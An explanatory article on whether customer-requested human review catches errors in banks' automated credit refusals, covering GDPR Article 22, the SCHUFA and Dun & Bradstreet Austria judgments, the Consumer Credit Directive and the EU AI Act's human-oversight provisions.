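# The right to contest a bank's automated decision: does review at the customer's request catch the errors?

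## What is review on request, and how does it differ from a check before the decision?

Banks and other lenders use software to decide many applications for credit. An automated decision is one that software makes about a customer, such as refusing a personal loan. It is "solely automated" if no person with the power to change it considered the case first. In a review on request, a person re-examines an automated decision only because the customer asked for it. A customer contests a decision by telling the bank that it is wrong and asking for a change. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives customers a right to contest some automated decisions and to have a person involved, which it calls "human intervention". The United States has no such general right but requires lenders to give specific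 reasons for a refusal, according to the same source.

Review on request can be very simple. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical insurer with a phone line where a customer can ask a human to reconsider the automated decision that shaped her contract. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, advises bank customers in *Your bank refuses to give you a loan* to ask for an explanation and, if necessary, contest the decision. In both cases, the review starts only when the customer asks for it. A bank can also have an employee check a case before the decision takes effect, or review its own past decisions without a request.

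### The path of an application

Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024), a guide for British community lenders, follows several applications through an invented lender, the All Welcome Credit Union. The applicants and figures are also invented, but lenders widely use the methods it describes. One applicant earns £33,000 a year and wants to borrow £5,000.

The applicant fills in a form on the lender's website, giving details such as income, employment and housing, and allows the lender to view transactions on their current account. After identity and fraud checks, the lender's system requests a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects credit histories and sells reports and scores to lenders. A British report covers six years of balances, arrears and court judgments, and lists searches by other lenders. This applicant's report shows that they were one month in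 arrears three times in the past year and applied for credit nine times in the past three months. It does not confirm that they are on the electoral roll at the stated address.

The report comes with a credit score, a number that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. A statistical model computes the score by weighting each item of information, using weights that an algorithm derives from the repayment records of earlier borrowers. A higher score means a lower risk, and this applicant's score is 478.

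The system then applies the lender's policy, a list of 21 rules. Decline rules reject applicants who are, for example, under 18, bankrupt, or asking for more than half a year's income. Referral rules send the case to a member of staff. An applicant who triggers none of these rules passes the credit check. Two rules use the score. One declines applicants below a cut-off of 550, and the other refers those between 551 and 625. Decline rules take precedence over referral rules.

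A score of 478 is therefore enough for a refusal, and it is the only reason for this one. No single entry in the report accounts for the score. The late payments, the many applications, the electoral roll and the fairly high card balances all lowered it.

All this can take seconds. *Building efficiency into credit decisions* (2023), by Experian, a credit bureau that also sells decision software, describes a decision that appears on the screen as soon as the customer clicks "Submit". FICO's *Loan Origination Automation*, also a vendor's account, reports that AU Small Finance Bank cut its turnaround from two days to 20 seconds for a quarter of its customers.

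The credit union tells the applicant that it has refused the application and explains why. If the applicant contests the refusal, the file goes to a senior underwriter, an experienced member of staff who assesses credit applications. If a policy rule caused the refusal, the underwriter checks that the system applied the rule correctly. If the score caused it, the underwriter reads the credit report and the other information and makes a new decision. The applicant cannot appeal further.

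Banks often ask for more than a phone call when a customer requests a review. The British bank TSB reviews only decisions from the last 30 days, asks for supporting documents, may run another credit check and answers within 10 working days, according to its *Appeal against a decline decision*. In *Why has my application been declined?*, Ulster Bank tells customers to visit a branch with any relevant information that was not in the application, and to prove their identity and address again.

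### Three places where a person can enter

Review before execution is a person's check of a proposed decision before it takes effect. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reserves the term "human oversight" for human judgment at this stage. The lender chooses which cases get this check by writing the referral rules. At the credit union, a rule refers applicants who have used between 81% and 100% of their credit card limit to an underwriter. One applicant has used 96%. The underwriter contacts the applicant and learns that the money went into an extension on a rental property. After seeing proof of ownership and a photograph of the nearly finished building, the underwriter grants the loan. At 101%, the system would have declined the same applicant without anyone asking about the extension.

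Another invented applicant meets two referral rules but also two decline rules, one for a court judgment and one for the size of the loan. The decline rules take precedence, so no underwriter considers that the applicant had fully repaid an earlier loan from the same credit union.

American mortgage lending has a similar arrangement. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, requires a registered underwriter to fully assess every application that the automated system refers. The customer has to wait but has not yet been refused. The lender pays for staff time on every case it selects, including the many where the reviewer will agree with the software.

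Sampling after execution is the bank's own check of a selection of past decisions, whether or not anyone complained. HUD's *V.A.2.b. Operational Compliance* (2015), part of the US housing department's handbook for FHA lenders, requires a lender to draw a random sample of rejected applications every month. The lender must check, among other things, that the reasons for rejection were valid and that someone with sufficient authority agreed to each rejection. Because the sample is random, a customer who would never complain is as likely to be included as one who would. The lender controls the cost through the size of the sample. The refusal stands until the check, which the lender has 90 days from the end of the month of the decision to carry out, so a refusal on the first of the month can wait about four months.

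Finding an error in a sample helps the customer only if the bank then acts on it. FDIC's *Fair Lending*, a checklist on credit discrimination, therefore has US bank examiners check whether a bank that finds violations will offer credit to the people it improperly denied and compensate them for their losses.

In review on request, the customer decides whether a refusal is reviewed, lives with it until the answer comes, and does part of the work by finding the evidence. The lender pays for each review only when a customer asks for one, but it also has a fixed cost. Fair4All Finance points out that even a lender that has automated all its decisions must keep underwriters who can carry out an independent review. In business lending, Lloyds Bank's *Lending appeals* also offers a review by another experienced lender within the bank only if the customer appeals.

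### Why lenders prefer to look afterwards

Fair4All Finance estimates that a lender with several years of data that grants several hundred loans a month or more can automate most of its decisions, possibly 90% or more. Having a person check every refusal before it is issued would lose much of the saving from automation, and applicants would no longer get an instant answer. It also may not improve the decisions. According to the guide, well-designed scoring models predict default better on average than experienced assessors do, although an assessor will sometimes get right a case that the model gets wrong. This supports having people review some cases, but it doesn't settle who should choose which ones.

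A lender can also reverse a refusal more easily than a loan, because undoing a loan means getting the money back. The FHA's rules fit this pattern. Lenders sample rejected applications after the decision, but they must also check a sample of approved mortgages before closing, when the loan is completed, as National Mortgage Professional's *New HUD Handbook* (2015) explained when the rule was new.

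In one of Fair4All Finance's examples, a good loan earns the lender £100 on average and a bad one loses it £400, so turning away a customer who would have repaid costs the lender a quarter as much as accepting one who defaults.

The customer's losses can be much larger, and a later approval does not undo all of them. A buyer who needs a mortgage by a fixed date can lose the house during the review. Someone who was counting on a loan to pay a bill may miss the payment, and if the bill was a credit instalment, the missed payment can stay on their credit report for years.

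A wrong refusal can also cost a customer interest, which builds up over time. In decision *DRN 5647416* of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against British financial firms, a customer said that TSB had refused her a loan several times between October 2022 and March 2024. She had wanted it to pay off a credit card that was costing her around £500 a month in interest. TSB replied that she had not met its lending criteria, and her complaint does not prove that it was wrong. But a customer in her position who did meet the criteria would keep paying that £500 a month until the loan was approved, and the approval would not refund it.

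One refusal can also lead to another. People who cannot get a loan from one lender try others, and lenders treat many applications in a short period as a sign of risk. The applicant with a score of 478 had made nine applications.

### What makes a decision wrong

A wrong refusal can mean either of two things, and a reviewer can detect one of them far more easily than the other.

In one sense, a refusal is wrong when the customer met the lender's lawful criteria but the lender refused because of a mistake in the data or in how the system applied a rule. Suppose some of those nine applications belonged to a different person with a similar name, and the score would have cleared the cut-off without them. A reviewer with the right documents can establish that. Lenders' own records contain such mistakes too. In *DRN 3929180*, another Financial Ombudsman Service decision, TSB could not at first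 submit a customer's loan application because its system held incorrect dates for his current address.

In the other sense, a refusal is wrong when the customer would have repaid. Nobody can tell this from a file, and such refusals happen constantly without anyone making a mistake. Fair4All Finance gives an example of a lender that examines about 5,300 past loans and works out that it can lend profitably only where fewer than 7.5% of borrowers default within 12 months, so it sets its cut-off at a score of 668. In the band just below, from 593 to 667, 9.2% of borrowers had defaulted, but the new cut-off refuses every applicant with those scores. Across all the bands below 668, 2,296 of 2,658 borrowers (86%) had not defaulted, and even in the lowest band 80% had not.

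These numbers are invented, and a year without default is not full repayment, but the same reasoning applies to any lender with a cut-off of this kind. Every one of these refusals is correct by the lender's own criteria, yet most are wrong in the sense that the customer would have gone a year without defaulting.

The lender also cannot easily count afterwards how many good borrowers it refused. In the guide's follow-up table, the rows for scores below 668 contain no repayment figures, because the lender no longer has borrowers with those scores, apart from a few exceptions. A reviewer who only checks that the system applied a rule correctly will uphold every such refusal that rests on a rule. A reviewer who reads the whole file after a refusal based on the score may spot a good borrower.

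A wrong approval is credit that the lender should have refused because the customer could not afford it, even if the customer repays it. Fair4All Finance describes a borrower who makes every repayment, but only by running up debt on a credit card. To the lender, this borrower looks like an acceptable credit risk. Customers who got the loan they wanted have little reason to contest the decision, at least at first, so review on request is poorly suited to catching this error.

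### Four conditions for a correction

Review on request corrects an error only if the customer learns of the decision, has grounds to doubt it, and contests it, and the reviewer then changes it.

When a lender refuses a loan outright, the applicant usually learns of the decision easily but has more difficulty finding grounds to doubt it. The applicant with a score of 478 may know that the loan was refused without knowing that the searches on the credit report mattered, or that some of them belonged to someone else. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This information need not be an explanation, since knowing how uncertain the model was about a case can also help.

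*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explaining a model's output is not enough to satisfy the right to contest. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) observes that research and regulation concentrate on telling people why a decision went against them. It considers access to evidence, a forum for the challenge, clear standards and effective remedies as necessary as explanations. For a loan applicant, these are practical questions, such as whether the bank accepts appeals, which documents it requires, and whether the person who reads them has the authority to approve the loan.

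The losses at each step compound. If 70% of the remaining customers with a wrong decision got past each of the four conditions, the bank would correct only 24% of the errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A reviewer who corrected every wrong decision that arrived would raise the figure only to 34%.

Review on request will miss some of a bank's wrong automated decisions, however good the reviewer is. How many it can correct and which it will miss depend partly on the contest rate, which is the share of affected customers who contest, and the overturn rate, which is the share of contested decisions that the bank changes in the customer's favour. Both also depend on what the law requires a lender to disclose and reconsider, which errors a customer can see, and whether some other check would find the errors that nobody contests.

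## What must a European lender do when a customer contests an automated refusal?

Suppose the applicant with a score of 478 had applied to a bank in the European Union, and the bank's system had refused the loan without anyone opening the file. Two EU laws would entitle this applicant to have a person reconsider the case, but neither gives anyone a right to the loan. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers many kinds of automated decisions, from loans to job applications. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive covers only consumer credit, but it also protects customers whose case a bank employee has already seen.

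### What Article 22 forbids and what it allows

Article 22 of the GDPR starts with a ban in paragraph 1, which gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a bank can hardly argue that a refused loan is too minor to count.

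The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a "right". A lender can therefore break it even if no customer objects.

Paragraph 2 lifts the ban if the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the customer has explicitly consented. Under paragraph 4, these decisions may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

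The contract exception suits lenders best because it requires neither a special law nor a consent form, but its scope is uncertain. European data protection authorities do not consider automation necessary if less intrusive means would achieve the same goal effectively. They accept that human handling can be impractical when there are too many cases, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. A large bank with a similar volume of loan applications can make the same argument, but it would be harder for a small lender whose staff already read many of the files.

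Under the GDPR's general rules, customers must give consent freely, and a bank that offers no other way to apply will struggle to show that they did.

Under paragraph 3, a lender that relies on the contract exception or on consent must give the customer at least three rights: to have a person at the lender intervene, to put their side of the case, and to contest the decision. If the lender relies on a national law instead, that law must contain the safeguards. According to the Court of Justice, these must include the same three rights, along with duties to use sound statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and correct inaccurate data.

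### Why the person comes in after the decision

As worded, the right to contest in paragraph 3 applies once the bank has made a decision. It does not require the lender to have anyone read the file before the refusal goes out. A bank that meets the conditions of an exception can therefore refuse thousands of applications by software and have an employee review only those whose applicants ask.

A lender can also stay outside Article 22 by having a person decide in the first place, because the article guarantees a review only when no person really assessed the application beforehand. If the credit union's underwriter had refused the applicant who had used 96% of a credit card limit, the refusal would not have been solely automated, and the applicant would have had no right under the GDPR to have it reviewed.

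That gives lenders a reason to have an employee do little more than click "confirm" on the software's result. The data protection authorities still consider a decision solely automated if an employee routinely applies the result without any real influence on it. To count as human involvement, the review must be done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person must consider all the relevant data, which an employee shown only a score cannot do.

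The authorities set nearly the same test for the review that follows a customer's request. The reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the customer has added. A call-centre employee who reads out the reason for the refusal and apologises does not meet this standard, and neither does one who agrees with the customer but cannot change the result.

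The lender must also make the rights simple to use. In the authorities' example of a refused loan, the lender explains the main factors and where the information came from, and gives contact details for customers who want the decision reconsidered. This guidance does not bind courts, but the Court of Justice has drawn on it in interpreting the GDPR.

### When a credit bureau's score decides

Many banks buy credit scores from a credit bureau. It is then unclear whether the bureau made the automated decision by calculating the score or the bank made it by acting on the score. *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA judgment, dealt with this question.

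A woman called OQ in the judgment failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose which items it had used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its business partners and that they made the decisions.

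OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22.

SCHUFA's position would have left her without an explanation from anyone. The bureau would have had no duty to explain, on the view that only the bank made a decision. The bank would have had that duty if its refusal was solely automated, but could not have fulfilled it, because banks generally do not know how a bureau calculates a score.

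The Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, and the Court of Justice held that this met the test. The judgment does not set a minimum percentage of refusals for this test.

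The credit union plainly decides on the score alone when an applicant falls below its cut-off of 550. Underwriters read the files of applicants just above it. If they refuse nearly all of these applicants, the score may count as the decision even though a person signed each refusal, whereas it is only one consideration if they approve a good share. A lender that wants to rely on its underwriters as a check therefore needs to know how often they depart from the score.

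The judgment also affects whom a customer has to approach, because the right to human intervention applies against whoever made the automated decision, and that may now be the bureau. Staff at the bureau can remove credit searches that belong to another person and recalculate the score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its staff may not know why the score was low. A customer with a wrong entry may therefore have to persuade both the bureau and the bank.

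When the Court of Justice ruled, more than five years after OQ's complaint, it did not decide whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. That depended on whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which the court in Wiesbaden had to decide. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how companies use scores and not how bureaus produce them.

### What explanation the customer can demand

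A customer who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what to dispute. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear how much a company had to reveal. The Court of Justice of the EU gave the most detailed answer so far in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

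A mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more, and lost in October 2019, but it still provided nothing further. CK then asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, to do so, but the city decided that the company had already told her enough.

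The company's explanation was of little use to her. It said that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. The administrative court in Vienna saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the facts.

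That court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's answer included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that all this was accurate.

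The Court of Justice agreed that CK had a real right to an explanation but did not adopt the expert's list. It reasoned that the right exists so that people can express their view and contest a decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because most customers could not use either. The company must give this explanation even if the software is complex.

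The judgment suggests that the company could, for example, tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The applicant with a score of 478 might learn that the score would have cleared the cut-off with two recent credit applications instead of nine. An applicant who had made only two would then see that something was wrong with the report, which they could not tell from an explanation that merely listed "credit history" among the factors.

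A clear explanation can still be false, as CK's experience shows. The judgment gives customers two ways to check it. They can use their general right of access to see what data the company holds about them and whether it is correct. The company must also explain any difference between the result it gave the customer and the one it gave the phone operator.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much of it, if any, the customer may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access where it would expose a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this.

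This protection comes slowly for a person who needs a loan. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, explains that the national court must still settle her dispute. Most applicants will want a usable explanation in the letter of refusal or soon afterwards, and a bank that depends on an outside score can provide one only if the credit bureau gives it the reasons. The data protection authorities expect a lender to be able to explain any score it relies on, wherever the score came from, but in the SCHUFA judgment the Court assumed that banks generally lack the information to do so.

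### What the Consumer Credit Directive adds

The EU's new rules for consumer loans avoid some of these disputes about who decided and how much software was involved. Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives customers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", without requiring that the assessment be solely automated.

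Under the GDPR, an applicant has no right to a later review if an underwriter has really checked the file before the decision. The Directive gives the applicant that right even then, provided the underwriter used an automatically calculated score, as nearly all underwriters do.

Human intervention under Article 18(8) has three parts. The customer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The customer can also give the lender their point of view, and can ask it to review both the assessment and the credit decision itself. The Directive is more explicit here than the GDPR, which does not expressly mention a review, and courts and authorities have had to work out what the GDPR's terms "human intervention" and "contest" require.

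Customers have the right to "request and obtain" an explanation, but only to "request" a review, so a lender could try to argue that it may decline a review. That would be hard to reconcile with the opening words of the paragraph, which entitle the customer to obtain human intervention and define the review as part of it.

Article 18(9) addresses the problem that customers may not know they can ask for a human assessment. A lender that rejects an application must tell the customer without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must also say so and inform the customer of the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. The notice need not include the reasons for the refusal, which the customer has to request under Article 18(8).

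Other parts of Article 18 set rules that the customer can cite when contesting a refusal. The lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and must verify it appropriately. It may not use social networks as a source or rely exclusively on the customer's credit history. An applicant refused only because of old arrears could therefore point out that the lender had ignored a steady income. The lender must also document its procedures and keep the information it used, so a reviewer should be able to reconstruct how it reached the decision.

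The same article limits what the reviewer can do for the customer. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the customer is likely to meet the obligations under the agreement, so a reviewer who wants to reverse a refusal needs evidence that the first assessment was wrong or incomplete. If the lender grants a loan after an incorrect assessment, it may not later cancel the agreement or worsen its terms for that reason, unless the customer knowingly withheld or falsified information. This rule protects borrowers, but it may make a careful reviewer more reluctant to approve a loan.

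The Directive does not cover mortgages, so a home buyer refused one by a bank's software has to rely on the GDPR and national law. The Directive also takes effect only through national legislation. Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a legal news site, reported when the Directive was published that member states had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. If a state is late, its residents generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private bank. Until the national law applies, they have only their GDPR rights and still face the question of whether the decision was solely automated.

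### Deadlines, independence and the standard of review

Banks can follow both laws and still run very different kinds of review. The Directive requires a bank to announce the rejection without delay, but Article 18 sets no deadline for completing the review. Article 12 of the GDPR gives a company one month to tell a person what it has done about a request under Article 22, and two more months if the requests are complex or numerous. Three months is a long time for someone who needs to buy a house or pay a bill. TSB's limit of 10 working days suggests that lenders can work much faster than the GDPR requires.

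Neither law requires an independent reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR provides for intervention "on the part of the controller" (the company responsible for the data processing), and Article 18 of the Directive leaves the review to the creditor. The bank can therefore use its own staff, and a reviewer whose manager set the cut-off has little reason to question it. Neither article prevents the bank from giving the review to a colleague of the person who wrote the lending rules, or to the underwriter who made the first decision, if there was one.

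The standard of review matters even more. The reviewer could check whether the software applied the bank's rules correctly, or could decide afresh whether this customer should get the loan. The data protection authorities' guidance points towards a fresh decision, because it requires a thorough assessment of all the relevant data and anything the customer adds. But it does not require the bank to give up its own lending criteria. If the credit report is accurate but the applicant proves that a brief illness caused the late payments, the reviewer must consider this. But if the bank's policy excludes everyone with a score below 550, nothing in Article 22 or Article 18 clearly obliges the reviewer to make an exception.

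For a customer who scored below the cut-off but would have repaid, the outcome of the review therefore depends on whether the bank lets its reviewers override the score.

The data protection authorities also recommend that companies regularly check their data for bias, audit their algorithms and test how accurate their automated decisions are. These checks do not depend on a complaint, but they concern the system as a whole, and a bank can carry them out without reopening any refusals.

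### How regulators found out about bad explanations

Data protection authorities can fine lenders that ignore these rights. Two German cases show what tends to set an investigation off.

In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros over a credit card application. The applicant had a good credit rating and a high regular income, but the bank's algorithm rejected his application without giving specific reasons. When he asked for an explanation, the bank sent him general information about its scoring and would not say why it considered him a poor risk. He complained to the commissioner, who concluded that the applicant could not meaningfully contest the refusal without knowing the specific reasons for it.

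HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a review of the year's fines by Hamburg's data protection authority, describes the second case, a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them. The authority did not disclose who had alerted it to this breach. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and made substantial efforts to improve how it handled such requests.

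Both authorities imposed their fines for the failure to explain the refusal, not for the refusal itself. Their decisions therefore do not establish that the software was wrong about these applicants, although a refusal despite good credit is an obvious reason to suspect it. The decisions also do not show how well the companies' human reviewers worked, because the customers had not received the information they needed for a proper challenge.

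The applicants in Berlin and Hamburg also had the advantage of good credit, which many others lack, and the Berlin applicant doubted the refusal for that reason. OQ in Germany suspected particular entries in her file, and CK in Austria had received information that contradicted the refusal. All of them asked questions, and OQ and CK continued for years. An applicant with a mediocre credit record and one wrong entry might accept the same refusal without question, and an authority that waits for complaints would then not learn of it.

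### Changes in the EU and the United Kingdom

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22 to make the contract exception easier for companies to use. Under the proposal, a solely automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. That would remove the main doubt about automated lending, which is whether a bank loses the exception merely because it has underwriters who could read the files. Customers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so lenders would rely even more on review on request as the safeguard.

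Member states did not take up the idea in their first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which went to national delegations in February. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped. EDRi welcomed this because it had regarded the proposal as an attack on one of the GDPR's main protections against harmful automated decisions.

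The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22. The European Parliament must still settle its position before the final negotiations can start. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, gives February 2027 as the expected date. The Commission's rewrite of Article 22 could return in those talks, but the present version applies for now.

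The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. British lenders no longer need one of the three exceptions to make a solely automated refusal, although strict limits remain for sensitive data. They must still inform customers about such decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. According to *Article 22A*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the text, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. A British lender whose staff almost always follow the score may therefore find it hard to show that a person made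 the decision.

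## Does the EU AI Act require a person to look before or after the decision?

The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive give customers rights against the lender that assessed them, while the EU's AI Act mainly sets conditions for the software, its supplier (the "provider") and its user (the "deployer", here the bank). Most of these conditions will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. A bank will then need trained people to oversee its scoring system, but the Act will not require any of them to read an application before the software refuses it, or to reconsider the refusal if the customer objects.

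### Which credit software is high-risk

The Act bans a few practices and reserves its heaviest remaining duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a score often determines whether someone can get an essential service such as a loan, housing or electricity, and that scoring can discriminate.

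These guidelines, published in May 2026, do not bind banks or courts. The Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The company expects supervisors to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a bank that classifies its system differently should have its reasons on file.

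A bank cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a person to the process. Under the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, only the intended use of the software matters, and the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people, as credit scoring does.

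Some refusals will still fall outside these rules. The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The credit union's score probably qualifies, because an algorithm derived its weights from earlier borrowers' records. The 21 policy rules, which people wrote, probably do not qualify on their own. The Act may therefore not apply if the system refuses an applicant only for asking to borrow more than half a year's income.

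Point 5(b) also exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as forged payslips or identity cards. Fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but the European Commission says the exemption then applies even if the lender also uses the result to assess creditworthiness. If the software flags a genuine payslip as forged, the applicant could be refused a loan without any of the protections for high-risk systems.

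Under the draft guidelines, several other systems are not high-risk, including those that assess only companies, those that only set prices, and those intended solely for premium credit cards or special loans such as travel loans. A system that is also used for ordinary loans remains high-risk.

Software that handles complaints about loan decisions is not high-risk either, unless it also evaluates creditworthiness. A bank could therefore use AI to sort requests for review, and the high-risk rules would not cover a mistake that ranked a valid request last.

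### What a person must be able to do under Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which it is used. A bank that develops its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

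The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to stop the system and, in any particular situation, to decide not to use it or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under the article, these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

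Article 14 describes what people must be able to do, but not how often they must do it. At a bank that used the credit union's software, an underwriter would have to be able to set aside the score of 478 and the refusal that followed, but the article would not require any underwriter to open that file.

Article 14(5) sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes picking out people in a crowd by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it is deemed disproportionate. The article has no equivalent rule for credit scoring and does not require even one person to confirm a refusal.

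The provider's instructions can still require a check before the decision. Article 14 lets the provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If a software company's instructions require banks to refer every score within 50 points of the cut-off to an underwriter, a bank using the software must do so. A bank that builds its own system writes these instructions itself.

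### What the bank must do under Articles 26 and 27

Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise their work. The bank must also monitor the system, make sure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the supervisor. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

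Monitoring finds some errors much more easily than others. Suppose a bank normally refuses 3,000 applications a month, and a fault in its data feed adds 600 wrong refusals. The total rises by 20%, and anyone who watches the monthly figures should notice. If the credit bureau instead attributes other people's loan applications to ten customers, and the bank wrongly refuses all ten, the total rises by only 0.3%. Each of those refusals looks like any other refusal for a low score, and the bank may learn of the mistake only if one of the ten customers contests the decision.

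Finding a fault also doesn't necessarily help the customers it has already affected. Article 26 sets out when a bank must stop using a system, but does not expressly require it to reopen earlier refusals.

The bank must inform people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. According to the Act's preamble, the bank should also mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The customer would then know that software played a part, but a general notice on the application form could probably meet the duty. The applicant would not learn from it that nine recent credit applications had lowered the score.

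Before first using the system, the bank must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Most private companies are exempt, but those that use AI for credit scoring are not. The bank must describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, and how people will oversee the system. It must also set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It must then notify the supervisor of the results.

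A bank therefore has to tell its supervisor how it handles complaints, but Article 27 sets no minimum standard for handling them. Amendments in 2026 reduced the paperwork. A bank that has already covered some of these points in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, can refer to that document or copy the relevant parts.

### Does the Act rely on review after the decision?

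The text of the Act gives good support to the common view that it lets software decide and relies on people to correct the mistakes afterwards. Lawmakers required two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but they did not require a check in advance for credit. Article 26 covers systems that "make decisions" as well as those that assist in making them. The power to "reverse" an output suggests that a person may step in after the software has produced it, and under Article 27, the bank is expected to have arrangements for complaints.

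On this reading, a bank could issue every refusal within seconds, but it would need trained staff to monitor the system and investigate unusual patterns, with the authority to suspend the system or change a result. Customers who objected could use the bank's complaints procedure and their rights under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

On the opposite reading, a person must look before the decision, because the purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks while the system is in use. A person can decide "not to use" a system in a particular situation only before it has made the decision. If refusals go out within seconds, nobody can realistically override one before the customer receives it, and a court could find that such oversight is not effective. A reversal may also come too late for someone buying a house.

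A cautious bank that accepted this argument would have an underwriter review some refusals before the bank sends them, such as those just below the cut-off, those based on conflicting data, or those for mortgages with a deadline. It could still automate the rest, because even on this reading Article 14 ties oversight to the level of risk and does not require a person to check every case.

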